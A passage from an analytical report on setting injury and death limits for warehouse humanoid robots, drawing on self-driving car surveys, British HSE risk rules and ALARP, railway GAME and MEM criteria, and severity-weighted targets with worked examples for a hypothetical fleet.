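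Liu and colleagues also checked the ratio with a separate group of 120 Koreans, who read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated its risk about as acceptable as another group had rated that of an ordinary taxi (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale). A self-driving taxi with average human safety had scored about half a point lower than the ordinary one. This gives some support to a multiplier of 5, but the study tested no multiplier between 1 and 5, so a taxi two or three times as safe might have scored just as well.

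Engineers have already started to use the figure. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites it as the level of safety that survey respondents expect. The researchers who first produced it were more cautious and told the interviewer in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* that a single survey was "not conclusive".

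### Why drivers ask for so much

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents a car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half considered a self-driving car, and the other half considered a car driven by an Uber or Lyft driver with a measured safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

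The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, adds that 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than average. Anyone who believes this has a reason to refuse a car that is only slightly better than average, and the people who rated themselves highest did demand the safest cars. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)*, also found that most of the American drivers in his online sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they thought their own driving was, even just to allow the cars on public roads.

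People also demand more safety from a machine than from a stranger who drives them, which overconfidence in their own driving does not fully explain. In a third study, with 1,925 participants, Shariff and colleagues found that the average person wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%. Half the participants had first read about people's tendency to overrate themselves. This lowered their opinion of their own driving and the level of safety they wanted from a human driver, but had no detectable effect on the level they wanted from the self-driving car.

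This reluctance to rely on machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is probably the more important result for a warehouse. A packer at the bottom shelf isn't handing over control of anything, so how well she thinks she carries totes hardly affects how safe she wants the robot to be. She is more like the taxi passenger, except that the robot isn't providing her a service. Someone who buys a cooking robot is closer to the driver, and if he thinks he never burns himself, he will want a robot much safer than the average cook.

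### Stated demands and actual use

The form of the question also changes the answer. The first American survey used a slider from 0 to 100% of accidents avoided. Avoiding 80% of accidents means being 5 times as safe and avoiding 90% means being 10 times as safe, so moving the slider from 80% to 90% doubles the demand. The second survey asked for a percentile instead, and being safer than 75% of drivers does not correspond to any fixed multiplier. Its instructions had explained safety as a lower chance of dying in a crash, so some respondents may have confused the two measures.

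People's use of robotaxis can't tell us whether they would accept a car only twice as safe as a human driver, because the robotaxis they ride in already roughly meet the survey demands. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's own research, based on more than 220 million driverless miles, found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers have. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. By these three measures, the cars are about 17, 5 and 3 times as safe as human drivers.

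The robotaxi figures also have wide margins of error. The institute says about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, and it had to discard roughly a quarter of the reported robotaxi crashes, some because they were duplicates or happened off public roads.

People may weigh safety differently when it is one feature among several. In *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, Stewart (2026) had Americans choose between packages of safety and reliability features. Their choices depended mainly on how often the car would ask the driver to take over and how it would signal a fault, and less on how it would fail safely. Stewart did not estimate how many times safer than a human driver the car would have to be, but the result is a reason to doubt that buyers would insist on a large margin.

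### The cost of waiting

A high multiplier does harm if it keeps out a machine already safer than people. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared the effects of allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves estimated that the 10% rule would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect cars. The cars would start saving lives sooner and improve faster with experience on real roads.

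Suppose that today's robots would cause 8 days-away cases a year in the warehouse, half the human total of 16, and that the operator waits three years for a model that would cause 1.6. Waiting would result in 24 more injuries than deploying today's robots immediately. By this calculation, waiting can never reduce injuries, because any robot that causes fewer than 16 cases a year is an improvement from the first day, provided that the replaced workers stop getting hurt.

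Bonnefon points out a gap in this reasoning. In his example, self-driving cars are 30% safer per mile, but people drive twice as far because driving has become effortless, and deaths rise from 7 to 10 a year. Similarly, if robots make it cheap to move stock all night, the extra work could cancel out a halved injury rate.

Koopman and Wagner object that Kalra and Groves assume the car's safety is known on the day of release. If there is a one-in-four chance that robots expected to cause 8 injuries a year will in fact cause 40, the average is 16 and early release prevents no injuries on average. Koopman and Wagner would still allow release under uncertainty if the developer has tested as far as is practicable, followed sound engineering practice and committed to investigating near misses afterwards. Their approach seems right for the fleet too, since a rate of 40 a year would become obvious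 within months and a small pilot would limit the harm.

Early accidents can also reduce public trust. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports a settlement of roughly $10 million and a fine from regulators, who concluded that the company had not been fully truthful. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

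American Automobile Association polls found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% in the six months to April 2018, which included a fatal Uber crash. If a bad accident kept the improved robots out of warehouses for 20 months, the delay would cancel out the 24 injuries prevented by starting early. It is unclear how often an accident halts a whole industry, and Waymo's robotaxis were still running in San Francisco after Cruise's had gone.

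People may react more angrily to an injury if the machine that caused it was promoted as a safety measure. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing, because the more effective vaccine also had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. An operator that introduces humanoids to protect its workers' backs should expect extra anger when one breaks someone's wrist.

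Consent is harder to address by comparing injury rates. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a writer who compares releasing AI drivers early to a drug trial, where a company can't sidestep the rules by arguing that patients would die of cancer anyway. The comparison is fair, but regulators do let people take unproven drugs if they volunteer and can leave the trial. A warehouse operator could copy this by starting at sites where the staff have agreed to the robots and anyone can ask for a transfer.

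The last reply is that early injuries may fall on people who gain little. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, which may explain the cluster but does not make it fairer.

Governments have acted before on small shifts of risk from one group of people to another. Bonnefon recalls that bull bars, the metal tubes on the front of some cars, slightly protected passengers, but British experts blamed them for two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year. The European Union eventually banned them.

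Delaying robots allows injuries that they could have prevented. This is a strong argument against requiring robots to cause many times fewer total injuries than people do, but a much weaker one against a strict limit on harm to bystanders, because introducing robots sooner may not make bystanders any safer.

### Multipliers of 2, 5 and 10 for the fleet

The table applies each multiplier to the fleet's 4 million robot-hours a year. The baseline for the death column is the death rate for people who move freight and stock by hand.

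| Multiplier | Net-harm limit, days-away cases a year | Same limit per million robot-hours | Harm-to-others limit, days-away cases a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 | One in 9 years |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | One in 19 years |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | One in 46 years |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | One in 93 years |

The hypothetical fleet causes about 7 days-away cases a year by dropping totes. It would pass the net-harm limit with a multiplier of 2 but fail with a multiplier of 5. It could pass without a better grip if people were in the way of fewer drops. Someone is now in the way of one drop in 50. If drops were the only source of harm, cutting that to about one in 110 would be enough for a multiplier of 5, and about one in 220 would be enough for 10.

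The survey multipliers apply to the net-harm limit, because respondents compared all the harm from one type of car with all the harm from the other. Dividing the harm-to-others limit by 5 as well would set it at a hundredth of the human total, far stricter than the fourfold to fivefold reduction that the surveys found people wanted.

For injuries, a multiplier of about 3 has the best support, and it would allow the fleet 5 cases a year. The example target of one case per million robot-hours is a little stricter, at a multiplier of 4. An operator could also start at a multiplier of 2 and raise it to 5 as its robots improve. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of waiting, though proving each higher multiplier takes many more robot-hours.

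## Risk limits from British safety law and European railways

Dividing the human injury rate by 3 or 5 makes a target stricter, but the target still depends on the accuracy of the injury count. British regulators and European railway engineers have long used rules that mostly do without that count. These rules limit one person's yearly risk of death, or set the effort that a machine's owner must make to reduce it, regardless of the safety record of people doing the same job. Their drawbacks for the tote-moving fleet are that the numerical limits mostly concern deaths and that the rules rely on knowledge engineers have about trains and reactors but do not yet have about learned robots.

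### Three regions of risk

The British limits originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power stations that workers and the public could be expected to tolerate. HSE did so in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to every kind of work. HSE wrote that document to explain its own decisions, but industry uses it widely, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues.

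HSE sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is so high that HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, except in unusual cases such as emergency rescue. A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. Between them are tolerable risks, which people put up with in return for something, such as a job or electricity. "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable", and a risk counts as tolerable only while its owner assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

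For deaths, HSE gives figures for the boundaries:

- A worker's risk becomes unacceptable at about 1 in 1,000 a year.
- For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups.

The limit for workers is very loose. If 500 people work at the fleet's sites and each faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed by the robots each year, the robots will kill one of them every two years on average. Americans who move stock by hand have a 1 in 18,500 risk of being killed at work each year, so the 2,000 workers the fleet replaced would have had about one death in nine years. The average British worker's risk is about 1 in 270,000 a year.

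HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in 1999/2000, the risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in British farming and 1 in 21,438 in construction. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE first chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs of the time, such as mining, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The limit is therefore itself a human baseline, drawn from some of the most dangerous work, and meeting it is a small achievement for a robot maker.

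The lower boundary, around one in a million a year, is more demanding. HSE compares it with the risk of dying from electricity, which is about the same. HSE's *Latest work-related fatal injury statistics* (2025) reports that 124 workers were killed in Great Britain in 2024/25, including 18 struck by a moving object and 17 trapped by something that collapsed or overturned. Deaths caused by a dropped tote or a toppling humanoid would most resemble these. The two categories make up 28% of the total, so the average British worker's yearly risk of dying in one of these ways is already about one in a million.

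HSE applies the limits to a hypothetical person, usually the one most exposed to the hazard, rather than to the average of everyone on site. Otherwise an employer could meet a limit by rotating staff. If four packers each spent a quarter of the year in the robots' aisle, each would face a quarter of the risk of one packer working there all year, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

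The figures are guidelines, and public concern can override them. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and the government normally licensed only activities that could endanger large numbers of people. After a public consultation, it still introduced licences for adventure centres. Home robots that injured a few children could well provoke a similar reaction.

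HSE (2025) is moving the framework onto its website and says it does not intend to change the principles. It is also reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on what is reasonably practicable. It has made no exception for machines with learned behaviour. According to board minutes published by HSE (2026), existing law already requires employers to manage the risks that AI creates in their workplaces.

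### Edwards and gross disproportion

In the tolerable region, the main requirement is to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The leading case on what that means began when part of an underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the mine. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 1949.

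The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make every such roadway secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains, the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

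Under Edwards, the owner must pay for a safety measure even when it costs more than it is worth, unless the owner proves that the excess is gross. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure at any excess. HSE has no formula for what counts as gross and says that the courts have given little guidance, but it believes that the allowed ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk. It bases this on another judge in the case, Lord Justice Tucker, who held that cost counts for less as the risk increases.

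HSE reports rules of thumb for deciding when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits. Its nuclear inspectors start from a figure used at the Sizewell inquiry, which allows a measure that protects workers to cost up to three times its benefits. For the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says a factor above 10 is unlikely.

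HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a robotics start-up has to meet the same test as Amazon. The operator can count the cost of buying, fitting and maintaining the equipment, and any output it loses as a result, but has to subtract any savings.

### A sensor on every robot

Suppose a supplier offers the fleet's operator a camera that looks down past the robot's arms and makes the robot hold on to the tote, well away from the shelf edge, while anyone is underneath. The camera costs £1,200 to buy and fit, needs £100 of maintenance a year and lasts five years, which comes to £340 a year for each robot, or £340,000 a year for all 1,000.

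Without the camera, dropped totes injure 20 people a year, and about 7 of them miss at least a day of work. If the camera prevents half of these injuries, it prevents 10 a year, of which about 3.5 would have been days-away cases. The median American days-away case from contact with an object or machine lasts five days, so fewer than half of the 3.5, perhaps 1.5, would have lasted a week or more.

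Deaths are harder to estimate. In the American statistics, contact with objects and machines causes roughly one death for every 590 days-away cases. At that ratio, the fleet's drops would kill about one person every 84 years, and the camera would prevent 0.006 deaths a year.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts a money value on each kind of case, covering the financial cost to society and the victim's loss of quality of life.

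| Harm prevented | Cases a year | Value per case | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury with a week or more off work | 1.5 | £45,600 | £68,400 |
| Less serious injury | 8.5 | £1,300 | £11,050 |
| Death | 0.006 | £2,264,000 | £13,600 |
| Total | | | £93,050 |

The cameras cost 3.7 times the value of the harm they prevent. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator has to spend up to about £279,000 a year, so it could argue that the cameras' £340,000 cost is grossly disproportionate. Discounting future costs and benefits, as HSE recommends, makes almost no difference over five years.

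An inspector should not accept that argument yet, because the result depends heavily on a guess about how well the camera works. If it prevented 65% of the injuries instead of half, the ratio would fall to 2.8 and the operator would have to buy it. A fitted price below about £900 would have the same effect. But if the camera stopped every robot for a minute a day and an hour of robot time was worth £10, the lost output would raise the ratio to 4.3. According to HSE's checklist, when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, exceeding the limit by less than that is not compelling evidence that a measure is unreasonable.

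The operator can also fit cameras to only some of the robots. HSE expects employers to check whether a measure that is too expensive to apply everywhere would be reasonable in the most dangerous places. If 200 of the robots work beside the low shelves where 70% of the injuries happen, fitting cameras to those alone costs £68,000 a year and prevents harm worth £65,000, which easily counts as reasonable. Cameras on the other 800 would cost nearly ten times their benefit.

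Routing people around the aisles, a cheaper measure, could cut the injuries from 20 a year to one every five years. The camera would then prevent harm worth about £930 a year at a cost of £340,000, which no plausible disproportion factor would justify. HSE requires the combination of measures that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, so the operator should estimate the cost of the routing before deciding on the camera.

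### Where ALARP is too lax or too strict for learned robots

The camera is an easy case because it has a price and somebody can at least guess its effect. Many ways of making a learned robot safer have no clear price or predictable effect. Nobody can say in advance how much another million hours of practice will reduce dropped totes, or whether it will make the robot worse at something else. So neither the operator nor an inspector can show whether the cost of further training would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under Edwards the burden of proof lies with the operator, so strictly the doubt counts against the operator, but a court would probably not require a company to buy training with no known benefit.

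A maker that has recorded what its last three rounds of training cost, and how much each reduced drops, can estimate the cost and effect of the next round. The estimate would be poor, but it would give an inspector something to question.

What is reasonably practicable also depends on whether the operator or the maker is paying, because a better model costs roughly the same to train for one robot as for 100,000. Halving the injuries from drops is worth £93,000 a year to the fleet, so over five years, with a disproportion factor of 3, it justifies spending about £1.4 million. A training run costing £5 million would be grossly disproportionate for this operator. A maker with 10,000 such robots in use could justify £14 million for the same improvement, so the training would be reasonably practicable for the maker. If inspectors looked only at operators, no single warehouse would have to pay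 for an improvement that would help all of them.

ALARP is too lax when a technology performs badly and every remedy is expensive. If the first humanoids dropped ten times as many totes and no camera was available as a remedy, the operator would have no reasonably practicable measures left to take. Under this test alone, the operator could lawfully run them until the risk of death became unacceptable. Robots that rely on machine learning may be in this position for some years.

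It can also be much too strict. HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. For industrial robots, established good practice is a fence. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* says that if good practice requires a machine guard, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs. Taken literally, this could keep humanoids behind fences permanently, since no one can yet show that a trained model protects people as well as a fence does.

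The operator can reply that the hazard is new, since HSE accepts that good practice may not exist for new hazards and then looks at the available options afresh. HSE also says it could not reject a design when the very essence of a business depends on it, though it expects such cases to be rare. A maker might claim that a humanoid has no purpose unless it can share an aisle with workers. That claim seems weak for moving totes, which a warehouse can do with conveyors or fenced robots, but much stronger for a robot that helps a nurse turn a patient.

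An old plant may lawfully be more dangerous than a new one, because modifying it is expensive and can itself be risky. Expense is not an excuse for running outdated robot software, because a robot maker can send an improved model to every robot overnight at almost no cost. ALARP would therefore seem to require the whole fleet to run the latest version, once somebody has checked that the update does not introduce new failures.

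ALARP also works one hazard at a time, and only on hazards someone has already identified. Koopman and Widen point out that current safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards, and that the car industry tends to reduce the risk from each one separately, without an explicit requirement to add up the risks. An operator could price a remedy for every known way a humanoid drops a tote and still overlook a way it could fall on someone.

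HSE advises relying less on estimates of likelihood when a risk is poorly understood. When the likelihood is very uncertain, it assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences. For a humanoid, that means planning for a fall rather than relying on an estimate of how rare falls are, for instance by keeping people out of the area a toppling robot could reach. The drawback is that an excellent balance record does little to loosen a robot's safety requirements until the record is long enough to be reliable evidence.

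### Injuries avoided elsewhere

The British rules also affect whether an operator may offset the injuries its robots cause by hitting people against the back injuries they prevent. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, the sloping platforms that catch falling objects before they reach the street. They protect passers-by, but a scaffolder can fall while putting them up. Because the scaffolder's fall is a different hazard, the employer has to reduce that risk separately, as far as reasonably practicable. If the risk to scaffolders is still greater than the risk the fans remove, the employer should not put them up.

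A strained back and a falling tote are different hazards too. On this reasoning, an operator whose fleet avoids 15 days-away cases among the replaced workers and causes 7 among other people cannot rely on the saving alone. It has to reduce the 7 as far as is reasonably practicable, and the total matters only as a backstop. This is stricter than the net-harm limit, which the fleet already meets, and more flexible than holding robots to the 0.8 cases a year that the replaced workers caused. HSE was writing about safety measures, and the case for an offset is, if anything, weaker for a robot bought to save wages.

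### GAME and the missing comparison

European railways follow EN 50126, a standard for showing that equipment such as signalling is reliable and safe. Engineers associate it with three ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable, called ALARP, GAME and MEM. These have spread to cars through ISO 21448, which also permits other methods, as Betschinske and colleagues note.

GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. A new train-control system may therefore cause more accidents of one kind if it prevents enough of another. The rule suits railways well because a new metro line is a lot like an old one and the operator has decades of records.

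Nobody has such records for a humanoid in a shared aisle, so the answer depends on which existing system the maker calls comparable. The fixed robot arm is the obvious choice, but its injury rate is low because it is fenced off. If the maker uses a human worker as the comparison, GAME becomes positive risk balance and has the same problems with choosing which humans to compare against.

The forklift is a more interesting candidate because it is a heavy machine that already shares aisles with people. In the United States, forklifts and similar trucks were involved in 84 deaths in 2024 and an average of 7,730 days-away cases a year over 2023 and 2024. The death rate for people who drive them for a living implies about 1.2 billion driver-hours a year, which gives 7 deaths per 100 million driver-hours and 6.4 days-away cases per million.

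At those rates, the fleet could have 26 days-away cases a year and one death every three and a half years. Both rates are higher than the human baseline of 16 cases a year and one death every nine years. They are also probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the hours of the many people who drive forklifts occasionally but not as their occupation.

Even a correct hourly rate would understate the humanoid's risk relative to the work it does, because a forklift carries a whole pallet and a humanoid carries one tote. If a pallet holds 40 totes and the two machines make the same number of trips an hour, the humanoid would need a fortieth of the forklift's hourly injury rate to match it per tote. The fleet's target would then be about 0.6 days-away cases a year, compared with 26 if the rates are matched per hour.

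A related version of the rule, GAMAB, uses "as good" in place of "equivalent". Betschinske and colleagues associate it with taking the limit from an established system's existing safety criteria instead of its accident statistics. For a humanoid, that would mean borrowing the requirements for industrial arms, including how rarely the stop function may fail. But engineers set that requirement for a machine that is safe once it has stopped, which a balancing robot is not.

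GAME can't help with the first generation of humanoids, which has no real predecessor to match. It should become more useful for the second generation, once the first has worked in warehouses for several years with good records of hours and injuries.

### MEM and the lowest death rate

MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, avoids the need for a similar machine. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, usually children between 5 and 15, and allows a new technical system to add only a small fraction to it. Engineers usually quote a rate of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. They allow one system a twentieth of that, on the reasoning that a person may be exposed to about twenty such systems:

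2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for each person. Anyone writing it into a contract should check the figures against the current edition of EN 50126, because the limit depends on the death rate used to calculate it. If the lowest death rate were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be half as high.

Turning this into a rate per robot-hour requires knowing how much time a person spends near the robots and how many are close enough to hurt her:

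limit per robot-hour = 1 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ (hours near robots × robots within reach)

A packer who works 2,000 hours a year with three robots always within reach has 6,000 robot-hours of exposure. The limit for each robot is therefore 1.7 deaths per billion hours. With ten robots around her, the limit falls to 0.5 deaths per billion hours. If robots are near her for only a quarter of her shift, the limits are four times as high.

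The calculation depends on treating all the robots as one system. A maker might prefer to count each robot as a separate system, so that each could add 1 in 100,000. Ten robots could then add 1 in 10,000, half the death rate that MEM starts from, and the allowance for twenty systems would be meaningless. The fleet should count as one system, and arguably so should all the humanoids on a site, whoever made them.

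MEM is the easiest of the railway rules to apply to a learned robot, because it needs neither an earlier system to compare against nor an estimate of what improvements would cost. But there is no particular reason to base a warehouse packer's risk limit on how often ten-year-olds die, except that the resulting limit is low and looks objective. The rule also ignores benefits, so it would set the same limit for a humanoid that carries patients out of a burning hospital as for one that moves totes.

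### The limits side by side

The table lists these limits alongside the death rates from injury statistics. The figures assume that 500 people work at the fleet's sites, that the robots run 4 million hours a year and that all 500 people face equal risk.

| Basis for the limit | Yearly risk to each worker | Deaths per billion robot-hours | Deaths caused by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 125 | One in 2 years |
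| GAME, compared with forklifts per hour | 1 in 1,800 | 70 | One in 3½ years |
| US hand freight and stock movers | 1 in 4,600 | 27 | One in 9 years |
| All US workers | 1 in 7,600 | 16.5 | One in 15 years |
| British upper limit, public | 1 in 10,000 | 12.5 | One in 20 years |
| US hand movers, divided by 5 | 1 in 23,000 | 5.4 | One in 46 years |
| All British workers | 1 in 54,000 | 2.3 | One in 109 years |
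| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 | One in 200 years |
| British broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.125 | One in 2,000 years |

The limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and the rates from injury statistics are all in the middle of that range. If a fleet only matched the death rate of American hand movers, the deaths expected among 2,000 workers would fall on the 500 who remain. Each would face a 1 in 4,600 risk of death a year, which HSE would call tolerable for a worker but unacceptable for a member of the public. The hypothetical fleet's drops alone, at one death in 84 years, put each worker's annual risk at about 1 in 42,000. That is within the upper limits but fails MEM, and it excludes deaths from falling robots.

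Under a limit on individual risk, the fleet may cause more deaths when more people share its sites. The table doesn't show this because it fixes the number of workers at 500. With 5,000 people on the sites, MEM would permit one death in 20 years instead of one in 200, although the robots and the hours are the same. HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total, and it sets a separate limit for single accidents that kill many people. An operator can address the problem more simply by also limiting the fleet's total deaths.

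A limit on deaths also does not directly limit injuries. At the American ratio of 590 days-away cases to each death, the loosest limit, one death every two years, would allow robots to put about 295 people a year off work, more than half the staff. The MEM limit of one death in 200 years corresponds to about 3 days-away cases a year, or 0.7 per million robot-hours, which is close to the example target of 1. This closeness is partly coincidence, and a falling 66 kg robot may well kill more often per injury than the objects and machines behind the ratio. If it does, the operator would have to keep days-away cases below 3 a year to stay within MEM.

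## Weighting targets by severity and irreversibility

A limit on deaths leaves out injuries, and a limit on days-away cases counts a sprained wrist the same as a lost hand. A limit on total injuries has the same problem. Suppose people in a warehouse suffer 18 bruises and 2 amputations a year, and after robots arrive they suffer 9 bruises and 4 amputations. The total has fallen from 20 to 13, so the robots would meet a target of 30% fewer injuries even though amputations have doubled.

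Safety targets for cars can also handle severity poorly. The automatic braking example that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448 sets its limit using a plain count of rear-end collisions, so a collision that dents a bumper counts as much as one that breaks someone's neck. Koopman and Wagner write that positive risk balance usually refers only to deaths, and they would add major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage.

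A plain count of injuries implicitly gives a death the same weight as a bruise, while a target for deaths alone implicitly gives nonfatal injuries a weight of zero.

### Grading an injury

Any weighting method needs severity classes, which are bands of harm, each with its own limit or weight. American statistics provide three: recordable cases without days away, days-away cases, and deaths.

Trauma doctors and crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which scores each wound from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The score describes the wound at the time and largely, but only roughly, reflects the danger to life. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* suggests that trauma patients with the same score for injuries to different parts of the body can have different chances of dying. *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French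 Departement* describes a companion scale, from 0 to 6, for the impairment likely to remain a year later. Its scores come from a consensus of 35 experts.

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, makes a simpler distinction. It separates slight injuries that normally heal, such as bruises, from serious ones that are fatal or normally do not heal, such as amputations. Engineers use this distinction when deciding how reliable a safety function must be. A related standard, IEC 62061, has four severity levels and classes a broken limb as irreversible, at the same level as a lost finger, although most broken limbs heal.

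### A limit for each class

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose giving each class its own limit. They wrote for self-driving cars, but the method works for any machine. The engineer first decides how often each class of harm may occur. She then lists every type of incident the machine could cause and estimates how the resulting harm divides among the classes. For each class, the total has to stay under the limit:

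(incidents of type 1 × share in this class) + (incidents of type 2 × share in this class) + … < limit for this class

Suppose the tote-moving fleet's operator sets its limits at about a third of the human rates, which allows 10 minor cases (recordable injuries without days away from work) and 5 days-away cases a year. Dropped totes alone cause 13 minor and 7 days-away cases, so the fleet exceeds both limits. Better routing that halved the drop injuries would leave room for 3.5 minor and 1.5 days-away cases from everything else. If 70% of injuries from robots bumping into people are minor and 30% are days-away cases, the operator could allow 5 bump injuries a year, but that would use up both limits and leave no allowance for injuries from robots falling on people.

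*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) turns such limits into a requirement for each encounter with a pedestrian, using impact speed as a proxy for severity. The maximum probability of an accident per encounter is the average time between encounters divided by the minimum average time allowed between accidents. If someone steps in front of a robot once an hour, and the limit is one serious collision per million robot-hours, the robot may have a serious collision in at most one encounter in a million. A limit of one harmless bump per 10,000 hours would allow a bump in one encounter in 10,000. A robot can therefore meet the stricter limit by slowing down near people, so that the collisions it cannot avoid are only bumps.

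Some fields set numerical targets only for the more severe classes of failure. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a system-safety framework with five severity classes, from no safety impact to catastrophic, and numerical targets for "major" and above. In civil aviation, the limit has traditionally become 100 times stricter with each step up in severity, reaching one in a billion flight hours for any single type of catastrophic failure.

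Separate limits prevent an operator from offsetting amputations with fewer bruises, but they can also rule out a robot that almost everyone would prefer. A fleet that caused no deaths, no days-away cases and 11 minor injuries a year would fail the limits above, even though the workers it replaced had 46 recordable cases.

### One weighted score

A weighted sum allows trade-offs between severity classes. The operator multiplies the number of cases in each class by a weight and adds the results. The table uses round, illustrative weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, so a death counts as much as 100 days-away cases. The human rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The human rate for the least severe class is the rate for all recordable cases minus the rate for days-away cases.

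| Harm to human workers | Rate per hour | Weight | Weighted harm per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable case without days away | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% |
| Days-away case | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 62% |
| Death | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 26% |
| Total | | | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

Deaths are about one in 700 cases but account for a quarter of the weighted harm. Over the fleet's 4 million hours, the human total is 256 points a year. The fleet's drops cause 13 minor cases, 7 days-away cases and about 0.012 deaths a year, or 95 points. By this measure, the fleet does 2.7 times less harm than the workers it replaced, slightly below the multiplier of 3 that surveys best support.

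A second hypothetical fleet shows how much the result depends on the weights. Its robots have a better grip and hurt fewer people, but they are heavier and sometimes topple onto someone. They cause 4 minor cases, 3 days-away cases and 0.1 deaths a year. The first row of the table counts all cases equally. The other rows keep the injury weights of 1 and 10 and change only the weight of a death.

| Weight of a death | Human workers | Fleet that drops totes | Fleet that topples |
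|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 46 | 20 | 7 |
| 100 | 197 | 84 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 95 | 134 |
| 10,000 | 850 | 203 | 1,034 |

The toppling fleet has the best score if a death counts as fewer than about 560 minor injuries, and a worse score than the human workers if a death counts as more than about 4,600. The robots are the same in every row. With a heavier weight on deaths, the operator also needs many more robot-hours to show that a fleet meets its target.

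Weights can also determine how a robot moves. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) defines the impact of a failure as the probability that it harms something multiplied by a severity value, since spilled hot coffee is worse than spilled iced water. The researchers tested four paths for a robot arm carrying an object over a table. They simply assigned the objects below a severity of 10 or 2. The planner adds the length of each path to its expected impact and selects the path with the lowest total.

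A short path that passed over more of the valuable objects had the lowest total, 1.71, against 1.72 for the next best. Raising both severity values by 20% would have reversed the order. In simulated drops, the average harm was 5.6 on the short path and 0.4 on the runner-up. These averages are rough because each path had only about 15 drops in 60 runs, but the choice between the two paths rested on a difference of 0.01 between numbers that nobody had measured.

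### Life-years and money

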